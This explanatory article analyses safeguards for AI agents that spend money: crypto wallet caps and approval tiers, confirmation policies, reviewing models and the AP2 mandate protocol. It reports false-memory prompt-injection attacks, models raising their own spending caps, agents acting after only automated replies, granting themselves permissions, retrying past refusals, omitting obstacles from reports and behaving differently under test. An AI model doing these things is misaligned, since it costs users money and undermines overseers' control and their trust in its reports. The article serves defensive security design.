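Just over 1% of ordinary prompt injection attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 3.7, but false memories worked 55.1% of the time across the three sets of instructions. Patlan and colleagues attribute the difference to models treating their own history as trustworthy. A false record of what the user wanted last week doesn't look out of place the way an instruction on a web page does.

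The researchers put the false record directly into the agent's memory, so these rates do not measure how often an attacker would succeed in getting one there. The models are also old by late 2026, so current agents may do better or worse.

Telling the model to seek confirmation seems to have helped, but part of the improvement came from agents doing less. Even without an attack, GPT-4o completed only 25 tasks under this instruction, compared with 122 by default, probably because it stopped to ask and the simulation gave no reply.

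More worryingly, at least 40% of the attacks on every model succeeded despite the instruction. One false memory in the study described a vote as already approved and needing no confirmation. If approval requests depend on the model, an attacker can manipulate it into skipping them. A wallet that requires the user's consent to sign does not have this weakness, because manipulating the agent does not remove that requirement.

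Further training worked better than instructions. Patlan and colleagues trained the open model Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct on 3,000 harmless requests and 2,199 blockchain requests extended with examples of false memories. They tested it with 121 attacks on 31 single-step tasks. Training reduced the attacks' success rate from 85.1% to 1.7%, or about two attacks, and raised the share of tasks completed correctly under attack from 44.6% to 85.1%. However, they did not report the trained model's results on longer tasks. An attacker could also try kinds of false memory that were not in the training examples.

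Patlan and colleagues also mention allowlists and confirmation through a separate channel, such as a phone notification. They regard manual confirmation as a last resort because it defeats the purpose of automation. That is a fair objection to confirming every action, but a weak one to confirming a large transfer to an address the user has never paid.

### Would the user also see a wrong summary?

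The benchmark scored what the agents did but not what they told the user, so it does not measure how often a deceived agent writes a false summary. The agent might, for example, name the attacker's address openly, which would give an attentive user a chance to object. It might call that address "your supplier" because the address is stored under that name in its memory. Or it might repeat the recipient from the user's original request while the transaction pays someone else.

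The experiments show only that the second and third possibilities are plausible, since the same false memory is available to the model when it chooses the recipient and when it describes the payment. To test them directly, researchers would need to plant false memories, collect the summaries and compare each one with its transaction. They would also need to show the summaries to people, some of whom might notice an unfamiliar address.

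Later research has tested explanations of transactions, though apparently not explanations by deceived agents. *TxSum* (2025) evaluated several systems, including one called MATEX, that explain Ethereum transactions to users. Three blockchain finance researchers judged whether each explanation was factually correct, matched the transaction's purpose and warned the user of risks, and the language model GPT-5.1 also graded the explanations. On at least one of these measures, the best system satisfied the human experts only about three-quarters of the time.

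*TxSum* also measured how closely the wording matched reference explanations, and MATEX scored highest. Such scores are a poor guide to safety because an explanation can match the reference in every word except the recipient's address and still score well. The experts' separate judgment of risk is more useful because they can mark down an accurate explanation that leaves out the danger.

Even a weak explainer can give a useful second opinion if it reads the transaction itself and cannot see the agent's conversation or memory. A false memory planted in the agent would then not reach the explainer, although a misleading token name still could.

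The agent's own summary can give the reason for the transaction, which neither a descriptor nor a simulation can provide. For example, only the agent can explain that it is swapping USDC because the boot shop accepts only WETH. A wallet could display that reason, labelled as the agent's, above the amounts and recipients it reads from the transaction itself. If the agent says it is paying the shop but the transaction pays an address the shop has never published, software can detect the conflict before anyone has to read the screen.

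## Crypto wallets that grade each transaction an agent makes

In 2026 several companies released wallets for AI agents that check each transaction against the owner's limits before signing it. Coinbase launched Agentic Wallets in February, and Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, launched Agent Wallets in May. The rules in both products either allow or refuse a transaction. WAIaaS, an open-source program, instead sorts transactions into four risk tiers and requires human approval only for the highest.

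### Caps and allowlists outside the model

In Coinbase's launch announcement, *Introducing Agentic Wallets*, Reppel and Nickerson (2026) treat human approval as an obstacle that keeps agents waiting. In one of their examples, an agent finds a better return at 3 a.m. and moves the owner's money without asking, because the owner has already set the limits. The owner can cap spending per session and per transaction. The keys stay on Coinbase's servers, where the language model cannot see them, and Coinbase automatically blocks dealings that it considers high-risk. A prompt injection can therefore change the agent's request but not the spending cap on it.

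What an agent can do depends on which Coinbase tools it has. One set lets it pay only for services that use x402, a protocol for payments between programs. The agent cannot send money to an arbitrary address, add funds or change its spending limits, all of which the owner does in the wallet's interface. The command-line version also lets agents send money and trade tokens. The first set is safer even with the same spending limits, because a thief would have to run a service that the agent is willing to pay in order to steal money.

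Developers who build on Coinbase's platform can write more detailed rules. Coinbase's *Policy Engine* describes an ordered list of rules in which the first match applies, and the engine rejects any request that matches none. If a rule accepting all payments up to 1 ETH comes before a rule rejecting a particular address, small payments to that address therefore go through. A cap in ETH doesn't limit token transfers, which usually send no ether. When an agent asks the wallet to sign a bare hash, the engine can't check what is being signed, so developers should normally forbid such requests.

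Circle requires owners who set spending limits to set four: per transaction, per day, per week and per month. If they set none, the default limit is 100 USDC a month. An earlier version of Circle's instructions gave 100, 500, 2,000 and 5,000 USDC as example limits. With these, a compromised agent could take at most 5,000 USDC in a month, compared with 15,000 over thirty days under the daily limit alone.

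Circle counts a token allowance at its full amount when the agent requests it, so an unlimited allowance in USDC would exceed any cap. This fixes the problem that made the SwapNet allowances look harmless. But the caps cover only USDC and the euro stablecoin EURC, and the contract allowlist checks which contract the agent calls, not who receives the allowance. Once the USDC contract is on the list, the agent can grant an allowance to anyone, up to the cap, unless the owner also restricts recipients. Circle's rules also do not affect existing allowances, which their holders can use without going through Circle.

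### A ladder from $10 to $1,000

WAIaaS runs on the owner's own computer, between the agent and the blockchain. It converts each transaction's value into dollars using outside price services and assigns the transaction to a tier. Wallet Guy's *SPENDING_LIMIT Policy*, a tutorial for developers, sets the tiers as follows.

| Value of the transaction | What WAIaaS does | What the owner can do |
|---|---|---|
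| Up to $10 | Executes it at once, without notification | Find it later in the records |
| Over $10, up to $100 | Executes it at once and notifies the owner | Stop the agent before it spends more |
| Over $100, up to $1,000 | Notifies the owner, waits five minutes, then executes it | Cancel it during the wait |
| Over $1,000 | Holds it until the owner decides | Approve or refuse it |

If the owner doesn't respond, a payment of $1,000 goes through after five minutes, while a payment of $1,001 stays on hold. The delay offers almost no protection to an owner who is asleep. A longer delay would help somewhat. Wallet Guy's tutorial *Human-in-the-Loop* uses 15 minutes with the same dollar amounts. It also lists three ways to send the owner a request: a separate wallet app, a phone notification or a Telegram message.

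Sorting by value alone would miss dangerous allowances. Wallet Guy's *4-Tier Security Model* lists the separate rules WAIaaS has for allowances. An owner can limit their size, block unlimited ones, or send every allowance to a chosen tier regardless of its value. WAIaaS also refuses any token, contract or allowance recipient that the owner has not listed. Owners can also set the tiers in units of a particular token, which helps when a price is missing or unreliable.

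### Fifty payments of $10

Suppose a compromised agent sends a thief $10 every minute. Each payment falls into the lowest tier, so WAIaaS executes it without telling the owner. If the tiers were the only safeguard, the thief would receive $14,400 a day.

The tutorial also sets a limit of $500 a day, so WAIaaS would stop the agent after 50 payments, less than an hour into the theft. If the agent sent $100 at a time, it would reach the limit after five payments and the owner would get five notifications. The tiers affect how soon the owner finds out, but the thief can take at most $500 a day either way. The tutorial's monthly limit is $5,000, which the thief could reach in ten days if the owner never checked the wallet.

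WAIaaS can also warn the owner when spending approaches the daily limit. *4 Security Tiers for AI Agent Transactions*, another Wallet Guy tutorial, adds a limit of ten transactions an hour. The fifty payments would then take more than four hours, which gives the owner more time to respond to a warning but does not lower the daily maximum.

If a wallet resets its daily total at midnight, an agent with a $500 daily limit can spend $500 just before midnight and another $500 just after. A rolling window, which always covers the previous 24 hours, prevents this. Ripple's business wallets use rolling windows, and Cobo's *Policy engine* describes windows from one hour to 30 days for agents' wallets.

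A cumulative cap can also conflict with the tiers. The *4 Security Tiers* tutorial has a $500 daily limit but gives a $5,000 payment as an example of one that needs approval. *4-Tier Security Model* says that WAIaaS blocks transactions once the daily limit is used up. If the limit applies to approved payments too, no payment above $500 can go through, and the approval tier is useless. If approval overrides the limit, the limit restricts only what the agent can spend without approval. Raising the limit to $5,000, as *Human-in-the-Loop* does, allows some approved payments but also lets a compromised agent make 500 payments of $10 in a day.

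A low cap on unapproved spending and a separate, higher cap on total spending would be better. Some services already come close to this. Fireblocks, which provides wallets to companies, lets them choose whether a transaction fails or needs more approvals when it would exceed the total allowed for a period. MetaMask's Agent Wallet refers a transaction to the owner when it would exceed a rolling 24-hour limit.

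MetaMask's *Outflow policy* shows that spending is harder to count for trades than for payments. If an agent swaps 10 USDC for ether and then swaps the ether for another stablecoin, MetaMask counts $20 of spending, although the owner still has about $10. An agent that trades often would therefore reach its limit without losing anything. MetaMask can also undercount, because it does not count signed messages that let someone take tokens later. When it cannot simulate a transaction, it tells owners to rely on allowlists.

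### What ERC-8196 adds

In most of these products, the owner relies on software run by the wallet company to apply the limits. *ERC-8196* (Cronian and Johnson, 2026) proposes a common interface for wallets that enforce such limits in a smart contract. The contract executes an agent's transaction only if it complies with a policy the owner has registered. The proposal dates from March 2026 and had final status by late November, so the text of the standard is settled, but wallet makers don't have to adopt it.

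Each policy names one agent and lists the actions it may take and the contracts it may use. It also sets start and end dates, a maximum value per transaction and, optionally, a maximum per day. The smart contract must look up the agent's risk score under a related standard, ERC-8126, and refuse the transaction if the score is above the policy's limit. The field for this limit is called "minVerificationScore" although it sets a maximum, so a developer who relies on the field's name could program the check backwards.

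The wallet must keep a log in which each entry contains a hash of the previous one, so that altering an old entry detectably breaks the chain. A dishonest company hosting the agent could also rerun the language model on the same input until it proposes the transaction the company wants. The standard includes a commitment to a random value to make this harder, but Cronian and Johnson acknowledge that some risk remains and recommend several independent hosts for high-value agents.

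An owner would still need more protection than ERC-8196 requires. The daily maximum is optional, so a compliant wallet can allow an endless series of small payments. The maximums are set in ether, and a USDC transfer sends no ether, so a wallet that checks only the ether amount would let through any amount of USDC. The list of permitted contracts doesn't restrict who receives the USDC, because the payment goes through USDC's own contract and the recipient appears only in the transaction's data.

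ERC-8196 also has no option for referring a transaction to a person. The contract either executes or rejects it, so an owner who wants human approval above $1,000 has to use other software for that.

### Choosing the threshold for approval

The WAIaaS tutorials do not explain why approval should start at $1,000. One way to choose a threshold is to compare what a request for approval saves on average with what it costs. The wallet should ask when

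p × L × d > c

Here p is the chance that the transaction is bad, L is the loss that the owner could not recover, d is the chance that the approver catches a bad transaction, and c is the cost of asking for approval. Without approval, the average loss is p × L. An approver would prevent a fraction d of that loss.

Suppose one transaction in 1,000 is bad, the approver catches 80% of bad ones, and each request for approval costs $0.25 (half a minute of someone's time at $30 an hour). The threshold is then 0.25 ÷ (0.001 × 0.8), or about $312. These numbers are illustrative, and the threshold is very sensitive to them.

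| Situation | p | d | c | Ask when the loss could exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 0.001 | 0.8 | $0.25 | $312 |
| Unfamiliar recipient | 0.01 | 0.8 | $0.25 | $31 |
| Long-standing supplier | 0.0001 | 0.8 | $0.25 | $3,125 |
| Preview that hides the problem | 0.001 | 0.2 | $0.25 | $1,250 |
| Request that interrupts urgent work | 0.001 | 0.8 | $2.00 | $2,500 |

A single dollar threshold for all recipients is therefore crude. With the same approver and cost of asking, a $1,000 threshold would be right if about one in 3,200 transactions were bad.

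The loss L can be very different from the amount on the screen. If a cardholder would get a refund nine times out of ten, a bad $1,000 charge loses an average of $100 after refunds, which is below the $312 threshold. The same payment in tokens to a stranger could lose the full $1,000. For an allowance, L is everything the recipient could take before someone revokes it. Insurance lowers L, and MetaMask's *Architecture* describes cover of up to $10,000 a month for eligible transactions that the company had deemed safe.

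The cost c should include the approver's mistakes. If the approver wrongly refuses one good payment in 100 and each such mistake costs $10, asking costs another 10 cents on average, which raises the threshold to about $437.

### Attackers, rare losses and tired approvers

The calculation treats p as a fixed property of transactions, but an attacker who knows the threshold can choose amounts below it. A $300 payment by a hijacked agent is almost certainly bad, yet it would go through without human approval. Twenty such payments would lose $6,000. Applying the threshold to the running total for each new recipient would catch them, unless the attacker used many recipients. Even then, a cap on all unapproved spending would limit the loss.

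Random checks could also help, because the attacker would not know which payments a person will see. If the wallet randomly refers one small payment in 20 for approval and the approver catches 80% of the bad ones they review, the chance of catching at least one of fifty bad payments is about 87%. This assumes that the approver judges each payment independently. The owner would also have to answer some requests about harmless payments.

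Average savings can also mislead when a loss is rare but very large. Suppose the chance that a $50,000 payment to a familiar supplier is bad is one in 250,000. If asking for approval catches 80% of bad payments, it saves an average of 16 cents per payment, less than the 25 cents it costs. A company that makes thousands of such payments might accept that result, but someone with $60,000 in savings should not, because one bad payment would take most of their money and they would have no later payments to make up for it.

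Owners also rarely know p well enough for this calculation. After 1,000 payments without a bad one, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as three in 1,000. At that rate, the threshold would be about $104 instead of $312. Requiring approval for every payment above a fixed maximum protects the owner if the estimate is badly wrong.

The formula raises the approval threshold as the approver's attention falls. At the 5% refusal rate of Anthropic's testers late in a session, the threshold would rise from $312 to $5,000. Payments between those amounts would be no safer than before, and would skip approval only because approval had become nearly useless. The owner would need a lower cap or an automatic check to cover them.

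More requests can make reviewers less attentive, so judging each request separately is not enough. For example, an agent might make 50 payments of $400 and two of $10,000 every day, with one in 1,000 payments bad. If reviewers catch 80% of bad payments, a $400 payment passes the test, since asking saves 32 cents on average and costs 25. The table compares asking about all 52 payments with asking about only the two large ones, again with illustrative numbers.

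| Requests per day | Share of bad payments caught | Average loss prevented | Cost of asking | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, for the large payments only | 80% | $16 | $0.50 | $15.50 |
| 52, if attention stays high | 80% | $32 | $13 | $19 |
| 52, if attention falls | 20% | $8 | $13 | −$5 |

If the extra requests tire the approver, the owner spends more on approval and also loses more to bad payments, including large ones, because each request about a $400 payment leaves less attention for the $10,000 payments. An owner could estimate this effect by occasionally sending harmless test requests that the approver ought to refuse, and could raise the approval threshold if the approver accepts too many.

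### Grading the agent instead of the transaction

A company can also assign one risk grade to an entire agent. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) proposes a method in which assessors score an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including its autonomy, the sensitivity of its data, how widely it could cause harm and whether its actions are reversible. A single 3 makes the agent high-risk, so that many low scores cannot offset one serious danger. Full autonomy also makes an agent high-risk. If the highest score is 2, the agent is medium-risk.

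Liu and colleagues grade a typical transaction agent as medium-risk. It scores 15 points out of 36, an average of 1.25, with a 2 for autonomy, memory and data sensitivity and a 1 for everything else. The average doesn't affect the grade, although they write that it helps to separate low from medium risk. Any agent with an average of 1.5 or more has at least one score above 1, which already makes it medium-risk or higher.

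The low total depends on two doubtful scores. Liu and colleagues give the agent a 1 for authority to act, which ARC defines as "read-only or advisory", although they describe it as executing purchases and payments. They also give it a 1 for reversibility, meaning that its actions are fully reversible. Under ARC's definitions, an agent that sends stablecoins by itself should get a 3 for full authority to execute transactions and another 3 for irreversible actions. Its total would then be 19, and either change alone would make it high-risk. Liu and colleagues present their scores as illustrations and warn that additional capabilities would easily raise the grade, but this type of agent executes payments by definition.

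Even with the right scores, a grade for the whole agent cannot determine which of its payments a person should approve. The same agent might pay $3 for data and later request an unlimited allowance. A high-risk grade that required approval for both would waste the approver's time on the small payment, while a medium-risk grade that let both through would put the wallet's funds at risk.

ARC is more useful for deciding what protections a company should build before it lets an agent handle money. For medium-risk agents, Liu and colleagues recommend limits on behaviour, a kill switch and closer monitoring. For high-risk agents, they add outside validation and sometimes board approval. Assessing the whole agent can also identify dangers that individual payments don't reveal, such as long-term memory that someone might corrupt. A company could combine the two methods by giving agents with higher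 risk grades lower caps and lower approval thresholds.

### Who may raise a limit

Raising an agent's daily cap from $500 to $50,000 exposes up to $49,500 more each day until someone notices, even though the change itself moves no money. With the same illustrative values for p and d, asking the owner about this change saves about $40 for a single day of exposure. That would justify several minutes of careful checking, a second device or a second person. Such changes are also rare, so a demanding procedure takes little of the owner's attention over a month.

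The owner has to give approval through a channel the agent cannot access. If the agent can use the owner's mailbox, a code sent there does not show that the owner agreed. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) reports that nine of ten leading models tested at Cornell Tech and Yale lifted users' spending caps when they could access the means of approval.

The services differ in what they require.

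| Service | What is needed to raise a limit | What the owner must keep from the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Coinbase, x402 payment tools | A change in the wallet's own interface | Access to that interface |
| Circle | A one-time code sent by email | The mailbox |
| MetaMask | Approval by email link or in the phone app | The mailbox or phone |
| WAIaaS | The administrator's master password | The password and any stored copy |
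| Ripple | Approval by a set number of people, if the company has arranged it | Credentials that can create limits |

WAIaaS separates the roles most clearly. The administrator sets the rules, the owner signs approvals with a private key, and the agent has a temporary credential that can do neither. But an optional unattended setup saves the master password in a file on the same computer until a person replaces it. An agent that can read that file could gain the administrator's powers, so it is safer to replace the password before adding any money.

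According to MetaMask's *Trading modes*, switching to a mode with fewer checks needs the owner's approval, while switching back takes effect immediately. This is sensible because an owner who suspects a problem can restrict the agent without delay. When the owner signs in with the phone app, the approval request also goes to the phone, which is safer than email if the agent works on the owner's computer.

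A company may need more than one approver, because even a careful one could be deceived or dishonest. Fireblocks' *Define Approval Quorums* explains that a set number of administrators must approve a policy change, and that any one of them can reject it before that number is reached. The exchange Kraken lets a company lock its approval settings so that no one, including the organisation's owner, can change them alone, according to Kraken's *Policies, approvals, and governance*.

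Ripple keeps an old limit in force until the approvers agree to delete it, so there is no gap in protection. But if the company has no approver group, anyone with the right software credential can activate a new limit immediately. Ripple also warns that automatic transfers it calls "sweeping" bypass the limits, so the permission to set them up needs equal protection.

A change that looks like an extra restriction can loosen the rules. In an example from Ripple, a wallet has a general limit of 10 ETH per transaction. Adding a 50 ETH limit for one credential replaces the general limit for that credential, so it can now send 30 ETH at a time. General rolling limits also stop applying to it. An approver who sees only "new limit: 50 ETH" could easily miss this, so the preview should show how much each credential could spend in a day before and after the change.

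MetaMask prompts owners to set their 24-hour limit on the first transaction and again whenever a transaction would exceed it. Owners are probably trying to finish a purchase at that point, so they may choose a generous limit to avoid further interruptions. It would be safer for the wallet to let them approve the one payment as an exception and to delay any lasting increase in the limit by a day.

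## Consumer agents that decide for themselves when to ask

A crypto wallet receives each transaction in a form that software can check against a rule, but an agent that shops through a web browser produces only clicks and keystrokes. A button marked "Continue" may open another page on one site and place the order on another. Companies that build general-purpose agents have therefore often relied on the language model to recognise which step commits the user's money and to ask the user before taking that step.

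### Operator's rules in January 2025

OpenAI's Operator was an early consumer agent that decided for itself when to ask for approval. It used a browser by reading screenshots and working the mouse and keyboard. According to the *Operator System Card* (2025), OpenAI graded actions by how much harm they could do and how easily they could be undone. Operator had to ask before completing a purchase, sending an email or deleting a calendar event, and it had to refuse banking transactions and stock trades. Its instructions, quoted in Willison's *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* (2025), told it to ask before the final step of a purchase but not before adding items to a cart.

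OpenAI first ran the model without safeguards on 100 realistic tasks. The model made 13 mistakes, five of them hard to reverse or possibly severe, including a wrong item in a food order. OpenAI then tested the finished agent, Operator, on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action, or only about 30 tasks per category. On average, Operator asked for approval in 92% of the cases where it should have, but OpenAI gave no separate figure for purchases. In another test, Operator refused 94% of the banking and other high-stakes tasks that it was supposed to refuse.

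OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that Operator's successor, ChatGPT agent, asked before every financial transaction in its test. It asked 91% of the time overall, which OpenAI considers an underestimate because the test wrongly counted many correct responses as failures. But it was less reliable at refusing high-stakes financial tasks such as account transfers. It refused 89% of them, compared with 98% for a later version of Operator.

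### Training, a second model and a fixed stop

By late 2026 OpenAI was using three mechanisms, which fail in different ways.

The oldest approach is to train the model to ask. Operator's model had learned a single confirmation policy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) explains that, with GPT-5.4, the company began training models to follow a written policy that it supplies with the task. OpenAI can now change the policy without retraining the model, and developers can write their own. The model still decides whether the policy applies to the click it is about to make.

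A second model can also check what the agent proposes. OpenAI's version, Auto-review, examines certain actions before they run, blocks those it classifies as unsafe and instructs the agent not to try anything similar. Anthropic's auto mode does the same for Claude Code. The agent doesn't choose whether the check happens, but the reviewing model can still misclassify an action.

A fixed stop is a step in the software that the model cannot skip. OpenAI added one on 13 November 2026 with ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its always-on background agents, called "dots", make payments. According to Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026), every purchase through the wallet needs a security check such as Face ID or a fingerprint, and Meta's agent Muse works similarly. The wallet pays with a token, so the agent never receives the card details.

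OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how much a written confirmation policy helps. The company tested its models in simulated workplace applications, on tasks designed to invite mistakes through ambiguous instructions, similar-looking items and complicated permissions. Every task could be completed safely. The table gives the rates of unauthorised transactions.

| Model | Without the written policy | With the written policy |
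|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 24.6% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.5% | 5.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.8% | 4.3% |

The policy prevented about four-fifths of Sol's unauthorised transactions but little more than a third of Astra's. Astra probably avoids the obvious ones even without the policy. It may not identify the less obvious ones as covered by the policy, in which case the policy doesn't help. OpenAI did not publish the number of tasks, so the small differences in the right-hand column may be due to chance.

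Auto-review produced a similar pattern on another set of difficult computer tasks, where harmful outcomes of every kind were counted. It cut Sol's rate of harmful outcomes from 22.0% to 4.3% but Astra's only from 2.4% to 1.8%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The reviewing model may judge some of Astra's remaining mistakes to be reasonable, just as Astra did, and so fail to catch them.

OpenAI also ran three of Anthropic's models on these tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 caused a harmful outcome in 9.5% of them, Claude Opus 5 in 11.5% and Claude Fable 5 in 18.3%. OpenAI is a competitor and designed the test, and it ran the models in a generic setup rather than in Anthropic's products, which have their own safeguards. OpenAI gave no result for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the Google model in its comparison.

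OpenAI tested the reviewer on records of its employees' dots at work. It had Astra edit the records so that an action was no longer allowed, for example by deleting the sentence in which the user permitted it. There were 30 such cases in each of six categories, including spending money or entering agreements without sufficient approval. OpenAI says the reviewer did well in general and slightly worse when it was unclear what the user had authorised. Thirty cases are few for a safeguard on payments, because even a perfect score would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 10%.

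### Fifty purchases in every thousand

Suppose an agent asks before 95% of the purchases that need approval. It then makes 50 of every 1,000 such purchases without asking. The harm depends on which purchases those are.

Suppose ten of the 1,000 purchases are mistakes, and a person catches 80% of the mistakes they are asked about. If the agent's failures to ask are unrelated to its mistakes, it will ask about an average of 9.5 of the ten. The person misses 1.9 of those and the agent never asks about the other 0.5, so roughly 2.4 bad purchases go through.

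But the same misunderstanding can cause both errors. An agent that reads "find me some boots" as an order to buy them will make an unwanted purchase and also treat the request as permission. If it fails to ask about five of the ten mistakes and 45 of the 990 good purchases, it still asks 95% of the time, but six bad purchases go through, two and a half times as many as before.

Published rates also depend heavily on the tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that Sol scored 98% for confirming financial transactions in July 2026, but it doesn't define the score or give the number of tasks. Two months later, the same model made unauthorised transactions in 7.4% of the treacherous workplace tasks, even with the written policy. The tests measure different things, so the results don't contradict each other, but a buyer who had seen only the first would have been too confident in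 the model.

Models may also be more careful when they suspect they are being tested. In OpenAI's simulation of coding work at the company, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of cases, compared with 0.76% in the original records, which came from several models. OpenAI found more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, according to a passage quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The new model did about as well as its predecessor on most tests of agents' behaviour but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. That is a drawback if the user relies on the agent's account of a purchase.

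### Why an average does not describe an attack

The average rate at which an agent asks for approval reflects only the situations that testers chose, but an attacker can search for a situation in which the agent doesn't ask and then reuse it. If certain wording on a web page convinces the agent that the user has already approved, the agent may skip asking every time it reads that wording, however high its average rate is.

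Attackers can also keep trying. The security company Gray Swan tested whether instructions hidden in outside material could lead agents into harmful actions, including unauthorised payments. OpenAI reports that, within 15 attempts per scenario, the attacks had an estimated 8.5% chance of succeeding at least once against Astra and 27.0% against Sol. If every attempt had the same independent chance, Astra's figure would mean about 0.6% per attempt. At that rate, someone who sent one such message to each of 10,000 agents could expect about 60 successes, and an attacker would have a 45% chance of success within 100 attempts. The real figure for 100 attempts is probably lower, because the attacks may never work in some scenarios.

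OpenAI's own tests of dots went better. In each of 100 runs, a dot received 500 simulated emails, 166 of them attacks that tried to make it divert payments, forward mail or reveal private information. None of the 16,600 attacks succeeded. OpenAI then let its attacking system repeatedly revise a single email in response to the dot's behaviour. All 100 of these chains of attempts, 2,638 emails in total, also failed, but the true success rate could still be as high as about 3% per chain. OpenAI also uses this family of attacking systems to train its models, so an attacker with different methods might do better.

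Human testers found weaknesses in how dots asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed the written policy, and the change worked in the scenarios the company retested, including some in which the user had told the dot never to ask. OpenAI says that known vulnerabilities remain, but that exploiting them typically takes considerable preparation and either very permissive user instructions or advanced techniques.

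A fixed stop protects against these attacks by requiring the user's fingerprint, which an email can't supply. But an attacker might still get the user to approve the wrong order. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop for you* reports that users can review the items and the total cost, and that the dot passes the delivery address to the shop automatically. If an attack made the dot send a stranger's address, the items and total would still be correct, so the approval screen should also show the address in the shop's order.

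### Needless requests

An agent could score 100% by asking for confirmation every time, so the rate of missed confirmations means little without the rate of needless ones. OpenAI has published much less about needless confirmations. Operator's reports give no figure for them, though they do give one for needless refusals, which fell from 30% to 13% on one test when OpenAI moved the agent to a newer model in May 2025. For Auto-review, OpenAI replayed 5,000 unedited requests from employees' dots to see how many it would deny. This is only a rough measure of needless blocks, because Auto-review may have been right to deny some of the requests.

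When attacks are rare, even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms. Operator had a separate monitor that paused it after detecting a possible prompt injection. The monitor missed one of 77 attacks and wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 ordinary screens, or about 0.34%. At that rate, if one screen in 10,000 contained a real attack, users would see about 34 false alarms for each real one.

According to Infobae's *OpenAI busca ampliar su nuevo asistente dots* (2026), Alexander Embiricos, who leads OpenAI's product team for businesses, said in October 2026 that the company had been criticized because its cautious initial settings made dots constantly ask for permission. By 2 December OpenAI said, without giving numbers, that dots had become less likely to ask for permission the user had already given but still checked before important actions, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants to Connect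 Dots AI Agent to New Users* (2026).

The improvement depends on the agent knowing what the user has already permitted, which is harder for an agent that works for weeks. OpenAI tested dots on chains of related tasks in which the limits of their authority often changed without the user saying so. When the number of tasks between the first and the last rose from five to ten, the share of runs in which a dot exceeded its authority rose from 8.6% to 19.7%. The violations were moderate, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, and none caused serious harm. But if a dot made the same kind of error with money, it could treat approval for one purchase as approval for the next.

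### When to rely on the model's judgement

The best argument for letting the model decide when to ask is that it can use context that a fixed rule didn't anticipate. A $40 purchase is below most thresholds, but the model may detect that it starts a subscription, that the ticket is for the wrong day, or that the shop's page contradicts the user's request. In the traces OpenAI inspected, dots commonly flagged suspicious emails, held back the risky action, and notified or asked the user. Dots also adapted correctly in all 17 test cases where someone explicitly changed their permissions partway through a task.

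A fixed stop doesn't change when the company replaces the model. GPT-5.5 scored 100% for confirming financial transactions, while its successor Sol scored 98%. If those scores held in ordinary use, Sol would make 20 of every 1,000 purchases without asking for confirmation. OpenAI found that in coding tasks, the GPT-5.6 models went beyond what the user wanted more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely.

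An agent may also ask for permission and then act before the user answers. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated cybersecurity challenges in which it could attack outside targets. Astra often tried to ask the user for permission (81%) but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%), and in some of those cases it recognised in its reasoning that they were automated. In one of OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, a user asked Astra to set up a helper program that would run every hour. Without asking, Astra gave the helper every available permission and turned off approval of individual actions. In both situations, a purchase that required a fingerprint would have stayed on hold.

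Blocking by a second model falls between the two. After Auto-review refused an action, Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by submitting a similar command, while Astra never did. Each new attempt by a less obedient agent gives the reviewer another chance to approve the action by mistake, so a refusal should stay in force until a person lifts it.

The model's judgement is safest when it can add approval requests but not remove them. The software would require approval for every purchase above the user's limit, and the model could also ask about a smaller one that looked wrong. But the software has to control every way the agent can pay. ChatGPT Wallet's check covers purchases made through the wallet. If a shop has saved the user's card and the agent is signed in there, the order might bypass the wallet, leaving only the model's own caution and the second model's review.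 Removing saved cards from shops that the agent uses would prevent this.

Requiring a fingerprint for every purchase also prevents the agent from buying anything while the user is asleep. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI plans to let users set spending limits and conditions for particular products, so that dots can complete matching purchases without a new approval. This would still be a fixed stop if software outside the model checked each order against the limits, but if the model did the checking, the user would again depend on its judgement.

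## The Agent Payments Protocol: approving limits in advance

If a user sets conditions for a purchase and leaves the agent to make it, the shop and the card issuer can't tell whether the order meets those conditions. With the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced on 16 September 2025, the user signs a mandate stating what the agent may buy and how much it may pay. Software at the shop and the payment companies checks the order against this mandate before any money moves. A crypto wallet's spending cap also limits what an agent can spend, but only inside one company's product, whereas AP2 is meant for companies that have no other reason to trust each other's agents.

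In April 2026 Google donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association best known for passkeys. Version 0.2, released the same day, lets agents pay while the user is away, for example to buy tickets the moment they go on sale, according to Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*. Mastercard also donated Verifiable Intent, a format for proving what a user authorised, which it developed with Google. Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026) reports that members from Mastercard and Visa chair the working group that will develop both contributions into standards. Nishant Kaushik, FIDO's chief technology officer, says AP2 standardises how companies define and communicate consent, while Verifiable Intent standardises how they verify it as evidence.

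### The parties and their two mandates

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines five roles, and one company may fill several. The shopping agent finds products and puts together the basket. The merchant sells the products, and its payment processor handles the charge. A credential provider, such as a digital wallet, holds the user's payment methods and releases a token for a particular purchase. The user gives consent on a trusted surface, which might be a bank's app, a phone's operating system or a fixed part of the shopping app.

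The trusted surface must not contain a language model. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every language model as a potential attacker. The other parties may use language models, but must do all their checking with ordinary code.

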